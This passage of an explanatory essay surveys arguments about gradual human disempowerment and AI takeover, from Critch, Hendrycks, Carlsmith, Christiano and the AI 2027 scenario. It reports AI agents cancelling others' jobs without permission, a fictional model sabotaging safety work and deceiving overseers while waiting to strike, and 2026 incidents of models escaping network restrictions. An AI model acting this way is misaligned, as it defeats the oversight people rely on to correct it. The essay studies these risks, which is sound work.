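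Critch retells the production web story with its parts changed to show that it has the same character, and people die out in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate fast enough to handle the companies' payments, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. A much faster version starts with trading programs that earn a digital currency, and within about a year the programs are building houses for a large part of humanity.

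In each version, competition counteracts attempts to change the outcome. If campaigners persuaded the largest automated steelmaker to bring back human managers, its deliveries would slow down, its customers would move to the next steelmaker, and the production web would still get its steel. The same would happen if engineers gave one company an AI system that looked after people's interests but took longer over every deal. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve individual systems, and thinks both are arguably necessary.

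The retellings show that the order of automation makes no difference if slower companies always lose and governments never agree to restrain the faster ones. Critch built both assumptions into every version, so the stories are not evidence that real competition is that strong. If a rule binds every steelmaker, none of them can gain an advantage by ignoring it. Critch also cites policy research which found that competitors have sometimes raced to improve their standards. He thinks some agent-agnostic processes could protect people, such as a market where private regulators compete to supply better oversight.

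### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition could also change the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it.

Natural selection requires variation, and AI systems will differ because companies give them different goals and limits. One company might tell its system never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its system not to get caught. Selection also requires retention, which means that later versions resemble earlier ones. This happens whenever developers copy a model, adjust it, or reuse its design or training data, so AI systems don't have to reproduce as animals do. The last requirement is differential fitness, which means that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems spread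 when customers buy more of them and when rivals imitate them.

Hendrycks expects this competition to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends to be selfish. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told to obey it, so it will generally make more money and attract more imitators. A system that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

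A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI systems companies use are so entangled with payroll and ordering that they are difficult to remove. In each round of replacements, companies discard 20 per cent of the ordinary systems but only 10 per cent of the entangled ones, and replace them with copies of the systems that remain. The ratio of entangled to ordinary systems then rises by 12.5 per cent a round (0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125), and after 39 rounds about half of all systems are entangled. This takes 39 years if companies replace systems once a year, but nine months if they do it weekly. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters, not the elapsed time, and that AI generations could be extremely short.

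His historical evidence is weaker. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas later, more capable systems taught themselves in ways their makers only partly understand. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that these are only minimum requirements. Evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it. Developers can borrow ideas from any rival and redesign a system from scratch, while a species has to change gradually through its own descendants. They consider domestication a better comparison, since breeders choose animals for docility and obedience. If buyers in the calculation above disliked entangled systems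 and discarded 30 per cent of them each round instead of 10, the ratio of entangled to ordinary systems would shrink by 12.5 per cent a round.

But breeders need to recognise the trait they want and be free to reject animals that lack it. A farmer knows when a dog bites, whereas a company may see only that its AI system appears obedient. Once the company depends on the system heavily enough, removing it would do the company too much harm. Erosion of control would therefore weaken the main safeguard in Boudry and Friederich's argument. They agree that superintelligent AI systems which "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. Boudry takes the evolutionary argument more seriously than its main rival, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI system reasons to seek power. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls that idea weak and speculative.

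### Harm without a responsible party

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell went on to classify the ways AI could harm whole societies. They first ask whether any unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the technology. If no group is, they class the harm as diffusion of responsibility. If one is, they classify the harm by what the group expected and intended. The technology may have had a bigger effect than the group expected, or a worse one. The group may have foreseen the harm and not cared, or it may have built a weapon on purpose.

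Critch and Russell classify the production web as diffusion of responsibility, along with the 2010 Flash Crash. Hendrycks's argument mostly belongs there too, because selection works across many developers, although a company that tells its AI not to get caught would count as wilfully indifferent. The distinction affects the remedy, since a court can punish a single company that is to blame, but harm with no responsible party calls for rules that bind everyone. Critch and Russell suggest the US Food and Drug Administration as a precedent, because it tests for harms too small for any one customer to notice, such as traces of lead in food.

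Critch and Russell also retell the production web story with two changes. The companies now aim at a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software has learned by imitating human business leaders. Extinction is also no longer certain. In the best case, people manage to shut the companies down and then endure decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. To explain why people might wait so long to act, Critch and Russell compare them to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and have to spend their lives protecting the trees.

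### Christiano's reply

Christiano had already questioned the story in 2021, in the discussion below Critch's original post. He agreed that competition would push companies to automate and to reinvest most of what they earn. But he argued that an AI system that serves its shareholders can do both as thoroughly as one that does not, and can still hand over the proceeds afterwards. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them for shareholders as it had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story must lack intent alignment, even though Critch had offered the story as a reason to work on problems other than intent alignment.

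Critch answered with the example of a board and its automated chief executive. At first they meet regularly so that the board can correct the system's understanding of what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them. The system may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival companies have already stopped such meetings. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but none can arrange it, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

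Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, in which small shortfalls can compound. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is not. The result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is nearly zero. Errors compound in the same way through Alexander's hundred layers of companies. But the calculation applies only if every error makes the last one worse and nobody corrects any of them, and an AI system that was trying to help its owners would presumably look for such errors.

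Christiano replied that a system that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment, so the two were partly disagreeing about the meaning of the word. Their substantive disagreement was over how much a company loses by continuing to serve people. Christiano thought the loss would be tiny unless intent alignment turned out to be difficult. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income, in an economy where the average is 99 per cent, would see their share of the world fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the share falls by less than a third.) Bostrom's hobbyists lost ground much faster because they gave up a fifth of their growth, compared with a twenty-fifth for Christiano's saver.

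Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He worried about an early period in which a slightly faster group of companies pulls ahead and others copy it to keep up. Each step would be too small to alarm a government. Christiano asked what would make that group faster, and they did not reach agreement. Carl Shulman sided with Christiano, arguing that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if honest AI advisers warned them that they were about to die.

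In 2024 Critch gave a different reason for expecting extinction. *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* predicts that between 1 and 10 per cent of people will knowingly tolerate an economy that replaces humanity, and that obedient AI will help them bring it about. Critch put the chance of extinction through this gradual process at about 50 per cent, and through an early loss of control over AI at a further 35 per cent. In 2021 he had put the chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom at 10 per cent or more. These are personal judgements, based partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. The newer argument depends on some people being willing to let humanity end, and it holds even if AI systems never drift from their owners' wishes. It therefore blames extinction at least partly on wilful indifference, whereas the earlier argument blamed nobody in particular.

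### Groups of AI agents in experiments

Both the production web and the evolutionary argument assume that systems which behave well individually can still produce a bad result together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five AI models in 77 scenarios where several people's requests compete for something scarce. In some runs each person had their own AI agent, and the agents could message each other. In others a single agent served everyone.

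The largest gap in the table below comes from scenarios in which 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the code scenarios, four programmers wanted their corrections included in a software release. For the computing and code scenarios, the figures show the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic scenarios, they show the percentage of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and anyone they displaced got a new one.

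| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth task, which involved group meals and bookings, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and the runs in which they did so usually scored higher. This is a small example of a group rewarding conduct its members would object to. In the meal and booking tasks, agents often placed the order before reading the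 relevant message.

Much of the damage was easy to repair. When software stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of runs that had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers just reran them. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the single agent. But as Paliskara and colleagues point out, nobody may be able to appoint a leader or issue instructions when agents belonging to different people meet in the ordinary course of business, and Critch's companies are in that situation.

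AI agents can cause trouble even when their interests don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave all the agents in a team the same goal. They asked either one agent, or a manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost an average of no more than $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending someone home cost $500, so treating 27 people would bring the average to $1,445. Keeping to the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half the cases.

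The teams tended to favor saving money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases that teams caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share a single agent caught. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap does not consistently grow with capability.

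Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. They use the term more narrowly than Critch and Russell do, to mean that agents in a team fail to deal with a problem they would deal with alone. Each programmer worked on one part, and often nobody tested the whole. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, and differences in whether anyone tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of that advantage. The 84 per cent figure calls for some caution because another AI model judged the agents' behaviour and knew how each run had ended. The explanation also fit the news task less well. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole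 system.

Neither study simulates an economy. No company goes bankrupt, nobody copies the winners, and each run ends long before one group could outgrow another. The people whose requests the agents handle cannot lose their jobs or their shares. The results therefore support the assumption that good individual behaviour does not guarantee a good collective result, but they do not test whether competition would remove people from production. The experiments also compare teams with a single agent that sees every request, whereas real economies have prices, contracts and courts to coordinate people who know only their own business.

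Neither study compared AI teams with human ones. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) made that comparison for route choice. Of 240 people, 129 kept their average travel time below 60 minutes, while no AI agent did. The study suggests that the agents reacted too uniformly to the same warning because they were copies of similar models. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a similar effect in groups of nine agents choosing between services. Groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service about equally often in both cases. An economy run by many copies of a few models might therefore coordinate worse than a human one for reasons unrelated to competition.

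An experiment to test the premise that divides Critch and Christiano would have to let companies grow. Researchers could give larger budgets to teams that produce more, allow some teams to stop consulting their users, and measure how much more slowly the others grow. If the teams that kept consulting users lost only a few per cent of their growth, Christiano's estimate would look about right. A loss of a fifth or more would favour Critch, at least under the conditions of the experiment.

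## AI takeover and the power people hand over first

The production web could escape human control even if no AI system ever sought power. A takeover requires systems that do seek power, and researchers disagree about how much people would have to hand over first. Some describe a world that has already put AI in charge of companies, ministries and weapons, leaving a hostile system little to seize. Others think a capable enough system could defeat a society that had given it no power. If they are right, erosion of control matters much less to the risk of a takeover.

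### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the case for worrying about an AI takeover into six premises. His report, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.

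Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was if all the earlier ones were true. The right-hand column shows the running product of these estimates.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability (%) | Running product (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65 | 65 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80 | 52 |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40 | 21 |
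| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 14 |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40 | 5.4 |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 5.1 |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10. He had warned readers not to put much weight on the original number. He got results from about 0.1 to 40 per cent using low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. Long chains of premises also tend to bias the total downward, because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain.

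The figures are best read as a historical estimate because they predate ChatGPT by a year and a half. AI has improved so quickly since then that the first two premises look much more likely to be true. Setting both to 100 per cent and leaving the others unchanged would raise the overall estimate to about 10 per cent.

Earlier delegation matters most for the fifth premise. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and Carlsmith saw a very big difference between that and disempowering everyone. A power-seeking system would need some combination of money, computing capacity, secrecy and people willing to work for it, and it could fail to get any of them. But he thought automated factories, power grids and weapons would be much easier for an AI system to control than ones that need human workers. The system's chances of taking control would therefore depend partly on what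 people had already automated.

Suppose that earlier delegation raised the probability of the fifth premise from 40 to 80 per cent and changed nothing else. The total would also double, from about 5 to about 10 per cent, because the probabilities of the premises are multiplied together. The 80 per cent figure is invented for illustration, and Carlsmith made no such calculation.

His 40 per cent may already allow for some delegation, because he thought much more of the world's infrastructure might be automated by the time anyone built these systems. Suppose he considered heavy and light delegation equally likely, and gave the fifth premise a probability of 60 per cent with heavy delegation and 20 per cent with light. The average would still be 40 per cent, but the total risk with light delegation would be 2.6 per cent instead of 5.1 per cent. How much keeping people in charge of institutions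 reduces the risk depends on the gap between these two probabilities, which nobody has measured.

### A trusted system in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company relies on a model named Agent-4 for its AI research, much of its daily business and its defence against Chinese hackers. Training has left Agent-4 with aims that differ from its written rules. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work and ask to suspend it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

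Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain still monitors everything, but mostly with older models that cannot follow what Agent-5 does. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only reassuring evidence, and the committee gives it more autonomy. By December 2027 it is becoming a trusted adviser to most senior officials, many of whom talk to it for hours a day. It could plausibly launch a coup by then, but people might still manage to "pull the plug". It waits because it would lose very little by delaying and could lose everything if a coup failed.

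In the story, Agent-5 persuades the US military during 2028 to remove people from more of its decisions, and AI-run special economic zones begin producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace deal and create a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. People's last plausible chance of keeping control comes in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack.

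Most of this takeover consists of people handing over power, but they hand over much of it because Agent-5 is so persuasive. Delegation is therefore partly an effect of Agent-5's abilities, not a separate cause. A system that could persuade any committee might gain the same powers from a society that had delegated very little before. The committee's first vote is the decision that depends least on superhuman persuasion, and the erosion behind it takes place inside one company over a few months. The vote could easily have gone the same way even if every ministry had kept its trained staff. Those staff might have made a difference later by noticing that Agent-5's advice served its own ends.

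In an alternative ending, the vote goes the other way, and OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another, and their lies provide enough evidence to shut the model down. People survive in this version because they can still take back the power they gave the AI.

Both endings describe what their writers find plausible, and neither is evidence that events would go that way. The writers' median forecasts for when such AI would arrive ranged from 2028 to 2035, all later than in the story. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits them with predicting how quickly coding agents would spread in early 2026. That success supports their judgement about the speed of AI progress, but it is little evidence of whether AI systems would betray people.

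### Three causes of lost control

Dan Hendrycks, whose evolutionary argument also concerns competition between AI systems, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper treats the erosion of control as only one of several dangers and describes three ways people could lose control of AI: by structure, by intention and by accident.

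The structural cause is the erosion of human control, which begins when companies automate to keep up with one another, as in the production web. People gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off a power grid, and armed forces cannot give them up without becoming weaker than their rivals. In this account, AI ends up with effective control through a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone seizing it.

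A single person could intentionally cause a takeover by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. The agent might steal money online, as North Korea's hackers do, and copy itself to many data centres. In the simplest version, it then takes over household and factory robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Having many robots in society would help the agent, but it could succeed even if no one had given AI authority over decisions.

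People could lose control by accident through what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over all AI research. They imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. Researchers could not safely test the later stages in advance, and existing safeguards are only partly reliable at the first stage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that running such a process at full speed would make losing control highly likely. People would need to hand over power only inside the laboratory, and the benefits office and the courts could still be working as they do now.

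Competition drives both recursive AI self-improvement and the gradual loss of human control. Governments might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of disaster to avoid falling behind a rival state. The countries that delegate the most to AI could therefore also run the most dangerous research, even if neither causes the other.

Handing institutions over to AI could undermine efforts to prevent a takeover. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues) proposes that states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, with physical attacks on data centres as the most extreme option. If the same data centres also ran a country's hospitals and payments, an attack would harm its whole population and would be much more likely to start a war. The country's own government would also be more reluctant to shut them down.

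### Takeover by capability alone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the smallest role to people's earlier dependence on AI. Bensinger and colleagues ask readers to picture superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which would give them almost two centuries of thinking time each week. This nation would win a conflict for the same reason that a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. A country that still had people running its ministries would lose about as quickly as one that had handed them over to AI.

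Faster thinking does not make experiments run faster, so Bensinger and colleagues accept that technology would not advance 10,000 times as quickly. They expect a superintelligence to reduce the delay by planning each test carefully and favouring tiny machines or engineered microbes that it could test and multiply rapidly. It could also prepare several plans at once, only one of which would have to work.

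Carlsmith gives more weight to physical obstacles. He points out that a system can be better than humans without being able to do everything, and that outperforming the best individuals is different from outperforming large organisations with good technology. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, some research needs laboratories and staff that are hard to hide, and people built the world's infrastructure for their own use. If these obstacles delay a system for several years, it will need human institutions in the meantime, and what they have already delegated to it will matter. Prior delegation makes little difference if the system can overcome the obstacles in a few weeks.

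For the same reason, the value of preventing erosion depends on how likely a takeover seems without that erosion. The institute's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If someone already gives Carlsmith's fifth premise a probability of 95 per cent, that probability cannot double, and even raising it to 100 per cent would increase the total risk by only about a twentieth.

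One reader commenting on the essay by Bensinger and colleagues objected that it assumed very fast progress and left out important steps. The reader thought the omission mattered even if two years with roughly human-level AI would be too short to solve the problem. Companies and governments would also be deciding during those two years how much work to give such systems.

Dependence on AI still plays some part in Bensinger and colleagues' account. They expect a hostile superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could strike decisively. They also warn that AI is becoming entangled with the world economy, which makes it more expensive to shut down. Governments could still keep critical infrastructure from depending on AI, though they may be losing the chance. In this model, delegation has little effect on who would win a conflict with a superintelligence, but it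 could affect whether governments prevent anyone from building one.

### People who use AI to seize power

Making AI systems reliably obedient would protect people from systems with aims of their own, but it could also help a few people seize power. In this kind of power concentration, control passes to a small group, whereas in an AI takeover no human has it. Carlsmith left this danger out of his estimate. It does not depend on his third premise, because AI that obeys the wrong people is enough to create it.

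In the alternative ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, and the president then merges the leading American AI projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The executives and officials in charge must decide whose orders the AI will obey. Some are tempted to build in a secret loyalty. The system would appear to serve the company and the government while everyone came to rely on it, but it would really work for a handful of people.

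Executives and officials can each find a respectable reason to seize power. An executive fears that the president will do so first, and the president thinks nobody elected the executive. Some hold back out of conscience, and others because their allies or the AI might betray them. The company has also switched to models whose reasoning people can read, so the researchers who look for dangerous aims would probably notice a hidden loyalty too. Eventually a committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials takes formal control. Its members can read one another's conversations with the AI. This makes it harder for any of them to plot against the rest, but it doesn't give anyone outside the committee a share of control.

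*AI 2027* quotes an earlier email, released in a lawsuit, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman against a structure that would let one person become a dictator.

People who use AI to seize power depend more than a superintelligence would on institutions having already delegated work to AI. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers, police officers and officials, and any of them may refuse. If AI does their work, the plotters need only control the AI. A system that is secretly loyal to the plotters is useless to them if nobody uses it, and it becomes more useful with each ministry that adopts it.

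Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that alone possessed superintelligence might gain complete dominance over its rivals, and that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove. By Bostrom's definition, such a government would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted. AI could make a tyranny last longer by replacing the people whose refusal to cooperate might otherwise end it.

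### How delegation could make a takeover easier

Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has said he is interested in the subject partly because he thinks gradual disempowerment increases the risk of takeover. He compared it to competition between AI developers, which also makes a takeover more likely, and acknowledged that he and his co-authors had written little about the connection in the paper. The threat models above suggest four ways gradual disempowerment might increase the risk.

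An AI system that already runs police and payment networks does not have to break into them. People also depend on such a system, which makes it harder to shut down. If officials in the imaginary country suspected the benefits system, they would have to choose between leaving it running and stopping payments to everyone who relied on it. OpenBrain's committee faced a similar choice, because the company would have lost its lead if it had suspended Agent-4.

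Delegation could also weaken the checks on a system. Suppose a ministry's experienced staff have retired and it now uses other AI systems to look for faults. The staff might have noticed if the system's decisions had begun to favour its own position, but the other AI systems might not. Finally, people may come to trust the system too much. In the scenario *AI 2027*, many people remember earlier warnings about AI that came to nothing, so they dismiss those who say that the AI system Agent-5 is gathering power.

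Handing power to AI systems could delay a takeover as well as make it more likely to succeed. Suppose a hostile system values full control at 100 points and being shut down at 0. If it acts today, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 30 points. If it waits a year, there is a 10 per cent chance that people discover its aims and shut it down. Otherwise, they will have handed over so much power that its chance of winning is 90 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth 81 points (0.9 × 90), so the system does nothing suspicious all year. A loyal system would also do nothing suspicious, so good behaviour while people are still handing over power is weak evidence of good aims.

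Better checks would give the system less reason to wait. If people had a 70 per cent chance of discovering its aims during the year, waiting would be worth only 27 points, so the system would do better to act immediately, even though it would probably fail. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether delegation weakens the checks. A society that kept good checks might see early, clumsy attempts that it could defeat and learn from.

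### Warnings and rival systems

Wide use of AI could make a takeover less likely, because weak systems are more likely to misbehave where people can correct them, and the more widely companies use AI, the more often somebody will see it go wrong. Carlsmith expected bad incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. He noted that nuclear accidents had contributed to large cuts in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that humanity had mostly chosen not to clone people.

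In his argument, warnings would mainly lower the probability of the fourth premise, which concerns power-seeking that causes a trillion dollars of damage. If wide use of AI halved that probability but doubled the probability of the fifth premise, the total would stay at about 5 per cent. It is therefore uncertain whether wide use would raise or lower the overall risk.

Carlsmith thought it too optimistic to rely on warnings alone. Developers may see a problem without being able to solve it, and penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings could stop while the danger remained. Some companies or governments may go ahead anyway because they judge the risk small or the reward worth it. Carlsmith compared this with climate change. Scientists first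 calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but governments had still not solved the problem when he wrote.

People can also get many of the warnings without giving AI much authority. A chatbot that drafts letters for millions of people will reveal plenty of faults without having the power to decide who receives a pension. Some faults will appear only when a system has real power, but a government could give it that power in one town before extending it to the whole country.

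Rival AI systems are another possible protection, as Richard Ngo argued in reply to Christiano. Carlsmith likewise expected a power-seeking system to face resistance from other AI systems, including some that people had successfully aligned. In *AI 2027*, however, China's leading model is the only party that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of telling anyone.

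A bargain between two systems is easier to arrange than one among many. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from a closer race, in which two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. When more systems have similar abilities, at least one is more likely to gain by exposing a plot. This helps people only if they can still understand the warning and act on it. Rivalry might also prevent any single AI system from ruling the world but still leave humans without control. Carlsmith observed that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run today, even though no single person or institution rules it.

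### Containment and hacking in 2026

OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run had got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training for two weeks, its second pause in a few months, after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that its models had compromised some of Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

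On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests of the two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The conditions favoured them, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave them extra access at the start.

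All of this happened inside or between organisations, and none of it required society to have handed over power. In both of OpenAI's incidents, the models gained access that nobody had meant to give them. This lends some support to the view that an AI system's capabilities can matter more than the power people have already given it, since systems that are better at breaking into networks depend less on being given access.

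But reaching a chatbot, or taking over an undefended network in a test, is much easier than holding power against people who are trying to take it back. The institute had set its models this task, so their success is evidence of skill, not of a desire for power. Defenders can use the same skill. OpenAI argues that defenders have an advantage, which may be brief, because AI can help them find and repair weaknesses before attackers can easily get similar tools.

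The pauses also show that an organisation could still stop training. After the first pause, OpenAI introduced rules meant to make stopping faster. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its new monitoring tools should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must halt the run if they cannot rule out a real problem in the next 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced training run of this kind.

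It was easier for OpenAI to stop because the runs it halted were still research. Once people depended on a model, the same decision would be much harder, however quickly the company could carry it out. A ministry that paid pensions through the model, for example, would need another way to pay them that day.

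## Accumulated damage and lost resilience (2024)

If a ministry stopped a faulty AI system and could not pay pensions for a week, people would suffer, but the country would recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that harms of roughly this size could still lead to an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system seized power. Each might leave society slightly less able to cope with the next, until another shock caused an irreversible collapse.

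### Decisive and accumulative risk

The paper first appeared in January 2024 and was later accepted by the journal *Philosophical Studies*. It contrasts two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk is that an abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligence takes over the world's computers, factories and power stations to make as many paperclips as possible. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover. Eventually a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

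Each gain in computing power makes the paperclip maker better at gaining more, and nothing checks its growth. In the accumulative case, by contrast, many separate AI systems each harm one part of society, such as the stock market or the news, and these harms worsen one another. Society may partly recover after each disruption, but its resilience still falls over the years. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, because each emission has little effect but together they change the climate.

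Many researchers treat social problems such as misinformation, surveillance and job losses as separate from the risk of human extinction. For instance, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that the concerns of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru are not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, work on the social problems also reduces existential risk. Governments would then need regulators in many sectors who share what they find, as well as central oversight of the most advanced AI.

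### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By 2040, AI assistants adapt their persuasion to each person, and every success makes the next attempt easier. Fakes are so common that people can no longer rely on official records or even messages from friends. Criminals hijack huge numbers of household devices to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely and increase surveillance when they resist, and people who expect to be watched stop voicing criticism.

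Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and AI trading systems make markets less stable.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the weakened markets, and the losses lead to riots. After years of fakes and propaganda, people distrust one another and the authorities, so restoring order is much harder. The upheaval also causes AI systems in hospitals and communication networks to make more serious errors. Each government is too busy at home to help organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

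The five harms worsen one another mostly after the attack. Before it, they develop largely independently, although some links are easy to imagine. For example, people who have lost their jobs may be more receptive to propaganda, and people afraid to criticise the government will report fewer of its mistakes.

The trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would also be a disaster for any society, even one with honest news and full employment. To show that the accumulated damage made the difference, Kasirzadeh would have to describe the same attack on a healthier society and explain why that society recovered. The scenario is least developed at the end, where war and disorder might become an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh does not explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding over the next century.

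Citizens' gradual loss of control over their institutions is only part of the damage. This loss matters most when governments cannot restore order because nobody believes them. Hacked refrigerators and mass unemployment would weaken a society even if its citizens kept that control.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Three legal scholars had already argued that a fragile civilisation could collapse without a spectacular cause. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrowed a formula from the study of natural disasters:

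Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes it more likely to succumb, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as when those houses stand in an earthquake zone.
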